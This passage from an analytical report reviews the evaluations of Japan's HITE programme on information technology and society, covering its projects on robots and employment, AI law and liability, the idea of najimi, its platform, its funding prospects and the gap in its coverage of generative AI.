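
### Jobs, law and values

The strongest empirical findings in these evaluations come from Isamu Yamamoto's project on the labour market. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had estimated that computers might replace 47 per cent of American jobs, and the Japanese media often reported that AI would take people's work. Yamamoto's team looked for evidence of what technology had done so far. It added questions to a long-running survey of Japanese households, digitised old paper records on industrial robots and interviewed 12 companies that had adopted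 new technology early.

| Change | Estimated effect on employment |
|---|---|
| 1% fall in robot prices, by industry in Japan | Up 0.44% |
| 1% more robots, by industry in Japan | Up 0.28% |
| One more robot per 1,000 workers, by commuting area in Japan | Up 2.2% |
| One more robot per 1,000 workers, earlier American study | Down 1.6% |

Using robot prices matters because a growing industry may buy robots and hire people at the same time, even if the robots create no jobs. When robots become cheaper, companies have a reason to buy more that depends less on their own growth. The team inferred from the contrast with the United States that the effect of robots depends on local conditions, such as employment practices and product markets.

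The evaluators rated the project "sufficient" and called it an achievement of which HITE could be proud. But they doubted whether it could forecast the future, one of its original aims, because the theory behind the robot findings was imprecise. The project's figures are good evidence against the claim that automation always destroys jobs, but we can infer little from them about later AI. Industrial robots are a different technology, and only about 3 per cent of the workers the team surveyed in January 2021 had AI in their workplaces. The household survey will continue, and may be the project's most useful legacy.

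Shimpo's project on law was also rated "sufficient". The evaluators credited it with contributing to a framework for transferring personal data between Japan and the European Union, to changes in Japan's privacy law and to a recommendation by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They wrote that it had gone beyond proposals and helped put new rules into effect. If so, it had more direct influence than most of what Kokuryo's team reported for HITE as a whole. But the evaluators did not say what the project had contributed to each of these changes, and Shimpo sat on a government council on AI before receiving HITE funding. They also noted that two promising subjects, the auditing of AI and a basic income, seemed to have faded away.

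Inatani's joint project with Britain studied who should be legally responsible when a person and an autonomous machine cause an accident together. Its researchers came from law, economics, philosophy, engineering, psychology and anthropology. The pandemic prevented them from putting volunteers in driving simulators, so they ran experiments online. A comparison with Britain suggested that differences between "Western" and "Eastern" ways of thinking may affect whom people blame when a self-driving car crashes.

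The evaluators were more specific than Kokuryo about Inatani's influence on government. They wrote that the project's work formed part of the theoretical basis for three economy ministry reports on governance. They did not cite anyone at the ministry, but they identified the reports, where the influence could be checked.

The evaluators mainly criticised the project for not yet fully working out its principles for assigning liability or its concrete legal proposals, the first two of its four goals. They also objected that "agile governance", the project's central idea of constantly revising rules, might make developers careless if they expect to fix problems later, especially when companies keep their algorithms secret. The overall grade of "sufficient" was thus due more to the project's new concepts and influence than to a finished legal scheme.

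Ema's project had the more practical aim of helping people notice the different values at stake before a technology comes into use. Her team organised events, interviewed people about their experiences and built prototype software called CSRW to make discussions visible. The evaluators praised her network, which included AI researchers, companies, officials and international bodies. They also thought the project had led AI researchers to consider the social effects of their own work, as HITE wanted, but they cited no survey or other measurement to support this conclusion.

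They were much less satisfied with the research. Ema's team had not explained which values conflicted or how, and it had not shown that the software could reveal differences in values. Most participants were on the side promoting AI, so the project had reached few people who were hostile to the technology or uninterested in it. The network also depended heavily on Ema.

### Recurring criticisms

The evaluators criticised Shoji's media work and, to some extent, Osawa's claim to update people's imagination for the same reason as Ema's research, though more mildly. The researchers had held many events and reached many people, but spent too little time analysing what they had learned. HITE wanted methods that others could reuse, and the evaluators worried that Ema's network and Shoji's exhibitions relied too much on gifted organisers to provide them.

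Poor documentation made the problem worse. The written reports from Yamamoto's and Osawa's projects left out analyses that the researchers had presented orally. Shimpo's report did not make clear what had happened to the work on management and economics. The grades therefore depend partly on presentations that the public cannot consult.

Several projects also had weak links with technology developers, a more serious problem for a programme meant to influence those developers. Hideyuki Ando of Osaka University (not the JST official of the same surname) had planned guidelines for designing technology that supports well-being. He dropped them midway and instead developed a workshop method built around a device for bodily communication between participants. The evaluators accepted the change as sensible but thought the project paid too little attention to how its results would feed back into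 the design of services. Suzuki's team had little contact with technologists, and the evaluators would have liked Yamamoto's team to include an AI researcher who understood labour issues.

The evaluators accepted part of the blame, writing that HITE's managers should have done more to connect Shimpo's project with others, to spread Osawa's results within the programme and to involve AI researchers in Yamamoto's work. They thought Suzuki, who had struggled to find suitable AI lecturers, should have asked the managers or his advisers for help. The managers' success in connecting the molecular robotics and responsibility projects was therefore not typical of all their work.

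In the final activity report, Kokuryo's team acknowledged that some projects had given up building and using planned software tools for the co-evolution platform, but it did not name them. The evaluations of Ema, Shimpo, Osawa, Suzuki, Yamamoto, Shoji and Inatani do not mention any such case. Ema's team built its software but could not show that it worked, Osawa's website was late, and Ando abandoned a set of guidelines rather than software.

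## The mid-term and final reviews of the programme

The steering evaluation committee reviewed the programme in 2019 and again in 2024. Kokuryo's team had nearly five years to act on the first review, so we can trace what came of each main criticism.

| Criticism in 2019 | HITE's response by December 2023 | Committee's view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Najimi was too abstract | A definition, but no indicators of social acceptance | Accepted the definition and did not mention indicators |
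| The platform had no clear final form | A statement that HITE itself was the platform | Saw a prototype and found the goal too vague to judge |
| Links with users and companies were weak | Seminars for business people and work with other JST programmes | Praised the links but wanted more with companies |
| International work needed to grow | Six joint projects with Britain | Strong praise |
| Nobody could see how the work would continue | Several options, none of them ready | Praised the effort but saw no prospect of success yet |

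### The meaning of najimi

The committee thought najimi was a suitable ideal, but the managers had not explained what conditions it required or how information technology differs from other technologies. In its 2019 report, the committee asked for a concrete explanation by the end of the programme, along with something like an indicator of social acceptance.

About a third of the finished projects described najimi in their closing accounts as a balance that people must keep adjusting, and several advisers took a similar view. Under the definition in the final activity report, technical development and the improvement of society advance together naturally, and people can resolve conflicts between technology and the society they want, or at least have the means to do so.

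The committee accepted this as a reasonable way to make a difficult idea more concrete. It thought leaving najimi open at the start might have attracted a wider range of proposals, and it recommended the approach for future programmes whose subject is still unclear.

The definition is better than the early keywords because it allows for conflict, but it is hard to apply. Suppose a carmaker and its customers disagree about who should pay after a self-driving car crashes. Under the definition, najimi could exist while the dispute continues, as long as the means to settle it were available. The team did not explain how to judge whether those means were good enough.

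Indicators of social acceptance would have helped here, but the team did not supply any. In the mid-term activity report, one intended outcome was that Japanese information technology would be highly acceptable to society, including abroad. The committee had wanted to measure this outcome, but the team left it out of the 2023 version. HITE had relevant work to build on, having funded a project on the social acceptability of personal-data systems and helped to survey public opinion on brain technology. The committee did not repeat its request for indicators in 2024.

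When HITE's managers and advisers discussed the definition, someone suggested that najimi might be close to AI alignment, research on making AI systems match people's intended goals, preferences or ethical principles. Kokuryo's team described alignment as a technical design problem closely related to najimi and called for more discussion, but did not develop the comparison.

Alignment and najimi overlap only in part. Alignment researchers usually take human aims as the standard and try to change the machine, while najimi also allows laws, habits and values to change. Najimi is therefore the broader idea, but it is a weaker test of a technology because people might simply get used to a harmful system.

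### Whether HITE built its platform

In 2019 the committee asked at what stage of a technology's development the co-evolution platform would operate, and on which problems. It also asked whether the platform's members would be interested parties or ordinary citizens, and who would use it after HITE ended. The committee warned the team not to stop at organising concepts and describing a future society. It wanted developers and the people who design rules to start meeting soon.

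The team eventually concluded that "HITE itself is the platform". It kept the three components (shared concepts, a community and tools) and added six functions, with examples of each.

| Function | Examples given by Kokuryo's team |
|---|---|
| Anticipate problems and imagine possible futures | Washida's foresight method, Osawa's science fiction prototyping |
| Develop a common understanding | Joint work on responsibility for AI accidents, agile governance |
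| Discuss the chosen problems | Programme retreats, Shoji's media project |
| Communicate with the public | END exhibition, online seminars |
| Look for answers with outside partners | Brain-AI and avatar collaborations |
| Build networks of people | All of these activities, and the work with Britain |

The team judged that it had broadly met its goal by clarifying what a platform needed to do, building a prototype and using it with outside partners. The committee agreed with much of this. In its 2024 report, it called the list of components and functions valuable, described the outside collaborations as trials of the platform, and wrote that even a prototype would not have existed without HITE.

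But it did not think HITE had established a platform. It thought the projects had shown that separate parts of one could work (a "proof of concept"). It also found that the goal had never been specific enough for anyone to discuss whether HITE had met it and, if not, why.

The team's claim has a serious weakness. If HITE was the platform, running the programme was enough to build it, so the team could hardly fail. The claim also conflicts with the promise of something lasting, because by the team's definition the platform closed when HITE did, unless somebody else took over its functions. The team partly recognised this, writing that somebody needed to carry the platform on and that its contents would quickly go out of date if the work stopped.

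The committee's verdict also needs qualifying. The goal was vague about the platform's form but clear that the work should be able to continue. The committee could judge HITE on that point, and more or less did when it found no prospect yet of keeping the platform going. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than either side's, which is that HITE tried out parts of a platform but had not secured a lasting one by the time of the review.

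Some of the vagueness came from RISTEX's way of evaluating programmes. In 2018 Kokuryo's team complained that the evaluation form assumed a fixed problem and goal, whereas HITE was supposed to discover its problems along the way. The committee agreed in 2019 that such programmes might need different methods. Yet in 2024 it still assessed HITE under the heading of concrete goals and ways of achieving them, and criticised the goal for not being concrete. As a compromise, the team could have kept its subject open but named a few groups of developers it expected to use the platform by a certain date.

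### Users, companies and international work

In 2019 the committee saw no sign that HITE's managers were urging projects to work with the people who would use their results. It had reason to worry, because most project members in the 2018 survey could describe those users only vaguely. The committee wanted companies and non-profit organisations to join HITE's management or its projects.

Kokuryo's team had suggested extra advisers but appointed none after the mid-term review. Instead, it tried to reach companies through events. Between October 2020 and November 2022 it held eight online seminars with Academy Hills, an adult education business run by the property company Mori Building. HITE's researchers discussed subjects such as care and personal data with entrepreneurs, writers and artists. Many Academy Hills members are business people, whom RISTEX had seldom reached.

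The team gave no attendance figures for the seminars, but business people were clearly willing to come to HITE's events. Nearly half the audience at its symposium in March 2018 came from companies. However, the committee had asked for business people to help run projects, rather than just listen to researchers.

In 2024 the committee praised HITE's links with ministries, industry and other research programmes. It also asked RISTEX to look further into cooperation with private companies, and said it was still an open question how to build a platform "visible" to society. So the original criticism still applied in part, though the committee put it more gently.

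HITE made more progress on international exchange, which the committee had asked it to increase. The joint call with Britain was a substantial response. The committee considered the call a kind of international expansion that earlier RISTEX programmes had not attempted, and hoped that others would learn from it.

The committee was mainly praising the arrangement, because it had little evidence yet of what the joint projects had achieved. When Kokuryo discussed the joint call's results, he described only one project, Nobuko Nagase's comparison of housework in Japan and Britain. It studied whether AI and robots could take over chores and what affects how men and women divide them.

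The team left two of the committee's smaller requests largely unanswered. In 2018 the team had listed four bodies abroad that did similar work, including the Partnership on AI, whose founders include large technology companies. The committee could not tell how HITE differed from these bodies. The team dropped the list from its final report and claimed only that HITE had been the first programme of its kind in Japan. The committee had also asked the team to consider how to express the idea of najimi in English, but the team had not settled on an English version of its definition.

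### Continuing without HITE's money

The team had hoped that part of HITE would support itself. In 2018 it required Shoji's project to become a self-supporting academic media outlet by the end of its grant. The final activity report does not mention whether this happened. The team acknowledged that the platform could not yet cover its own costs. Partners had paid some of the costs of the brain-AI collaboration, the avatar collaboration and the Academy Hills seminars, but this was not regular income.

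The team considered four ways to continue:

| Option | Team's assessment |
|---|---|
| An independent association | Unrealistic without a strong and reliable sponsor |
| More university courses on ELSI | Possible, but dependent on each university |
| Cooperation with new university centres for ELSI | Realistic for passing on some contacts and methods |
| A permanent unit within JST | Difficult under JST's current organisation |

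The team concluded that the most practical course was for RISTEX to keep funding similar programmes. The committee credited the team with exploring the question but wanted a more workable plan. It also suggested more definite steps to train people, such as school programmes and staff exchanges with similar programmes in Japan and abroad.

Kokuryo's team could not guarantee funding after its own budget ended, and the committee called this a fundamental problem for Japan's science and innovation policy. But the committee had raised the problem in 2019, and the team's final proposals still had no named partner, budget or date.

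### What the committee praised

The committee thought well of HITE's management in both reviews. It approved of how the team had sorted projects into five categories and then asked for more proposals in the categories that had too few. In 2019 it found much more exchange between projects than in other RISTEX programmes, and singled out the joint work by philosophers, psychologists and lawyers as rare.

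In 2024 it especially praised HITE's booklets and its collaborations with the brain-AI and avatar researchers. It wrote that HITE's experience of working across boundaries could become a leading model for RISTEX.

Much of this praise is well supported, because the committee could see from the records which calls the team had changed and which groups had worked together. It had less evidence about effects. For example, it credited the booklets with making dialogue with society possible. One issue had needed a second printing by 2018, which is a sign of demand, but the committee cited no evidence of what readers had learned or how they had responded.

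The committee also reasoned that other programmes had approached HITE because it had chosen the right problems and projects. A simpler explanation for the brain-AI collaboration is that RISTEX had no other ELSI programme to offer at the time.

### Project results and generative AI

The committee made two further criticisms in 2024. The first was that it could not tell from the activity report how the managers assessed the projects' results as a whole, or where they thought HITE had fallen short. The managers had stated that every project contributed to the platform's functions and had picked out the work of Washida and Osawa as especially useful, but they had said little about which projects had contributed less, or why.

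By December 2023, Kokuryo and his advisers had already found recurring weaknesses when they evaluated individual projects. If the team had brought these findings together, the committee would have had much of what it was looking for.

The second criticism was about generative AI, which the committee would have liked the programme and its projects to cover more. It thought that generative AI had probably changed what najimi would mean in practice. The committee also said that starting HITE before such systems appeared was something to be proud of.

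Kokuryo's team explained that its last call for proposals had been in 2019, so it had never invited projects specifically on generative AI. By the time the technology spread, HITE was coming to an end. The team listed generative AI as a subject that still needed work.

The explanation accounts for the choice of projects better than it accounts for the lack of later work. Seven of the 24 projects were still running when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, although one had only four months left. RISTEX had also found extra money for HITE's researchers to join the brain-AI collaboration, so the programme had some ability to take on new work.

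HITE's researchers did comment on AI. The final activity report lists a statement on generative AI by Japan's association of science fiction writers, which Osawa led, and policy proposals on AI governance from October 2023 by Ema and Hiroshi Nakagawa. But the programme team did not use this work to reconsider najimi or the platform in any detail.

Generative AI was also a hard test of HITE's first function, anticipating problems. In December 2018 the team had written that the peak of the AI boom had passed. Few people foresaw how quickly generative AI would spread, so the team's failure to do so is weak evidence against HITE's methods, but it is a good reason for such a programme to reserve money for new subjects.

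The committee placed part of this criticism under "unexpected outcomes", where the team had reported none. The heading fits poorly, since HITE did not cause the spread of generative AI. But it is still hard to accept that there were no unexpected outcomes, because the evaluation of Shoji's project credits it with reaching a wider audience than expected, and Tokyu's decision to stage its own version of END was not part of HITE's original plan.

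### Recommendations and later developments

The committee's main recommendations in 2024 were for RISTEX:

- Continue funding research and practical work on information technology and society.
- Allow programmes to reorganise projects, extend them and move money as technology changes.
- Act as a permanent base for a platform, in addition to funding separate projects.
- Set up programmes that can work alongside large technology projects.
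- Provide a budget for the work of supervisors and advisers, and agree on that work when appointing them.

One argument for continued funding was that Japan had few specialists in the field. The committee expected steady funding to attract young researchers. It also worried that the many organisations now studying generative AI would work in isolation from one another. Kokuryo added that because government officials change posts often, Japan needs researchers who can take part in international discussions on AI for years at a time, but he had heard that much of this work was unpaid.

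The committee went further than Kokuryo's team on a permanent base, which the team had thought JST would find difficult to create. The recommendation about advisers addressed a problem that some advisers had raised in 2018, when they said their other jobs limited what they could do and suggested dedicated posts.

RISTEX has another ELSI programme, RInCA, which covers science and technology in general. In 2024 the committee described it as a later programme and hoped that it would produce collaborations like HITE's. RInCA already had a supervisor by October 2021, so it did not result from the 2024 recommendations.

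RISTEX set up RInCA some time after July 2019, by which time the committee had first asked it to consider continued funding for such work, including on subjects like gene editing. That advice may have had some influence, but neither the committee nor Kokuryo's team said that RInCA grew out of HITE. The two programmes overlapped for several years and held a joint meeting, through which HITE's managers hoped to pass on their network.

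The committee made similar requests in JST's *SDGs の達成に向けた共創的研究開発プログラム（社会的孤立・孤独の予防と多様な社会的ネットワークの構築） 中間評価報告書* (2025), a mid-term review of a RISTEX programme on loneliness and social isolation. It asked RISTEX to consider extra money and longer grants for good projects, and suggested that new programmes could support earlier projects on related subjects.

The committee praised the loneliness programme for giving projects extra money to work together, expand abroad and support young researchers. This resembles the flexibility it had recommended after reviewing HITE. However, the loneliness programme had begun in 2021, and the committee did not link the programme's budgets to HITE.

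It also asked RISTEX to find ways to track the long-term effects of its work, noting that some might take about ten years to measure. A study of that length would also suit HITE.
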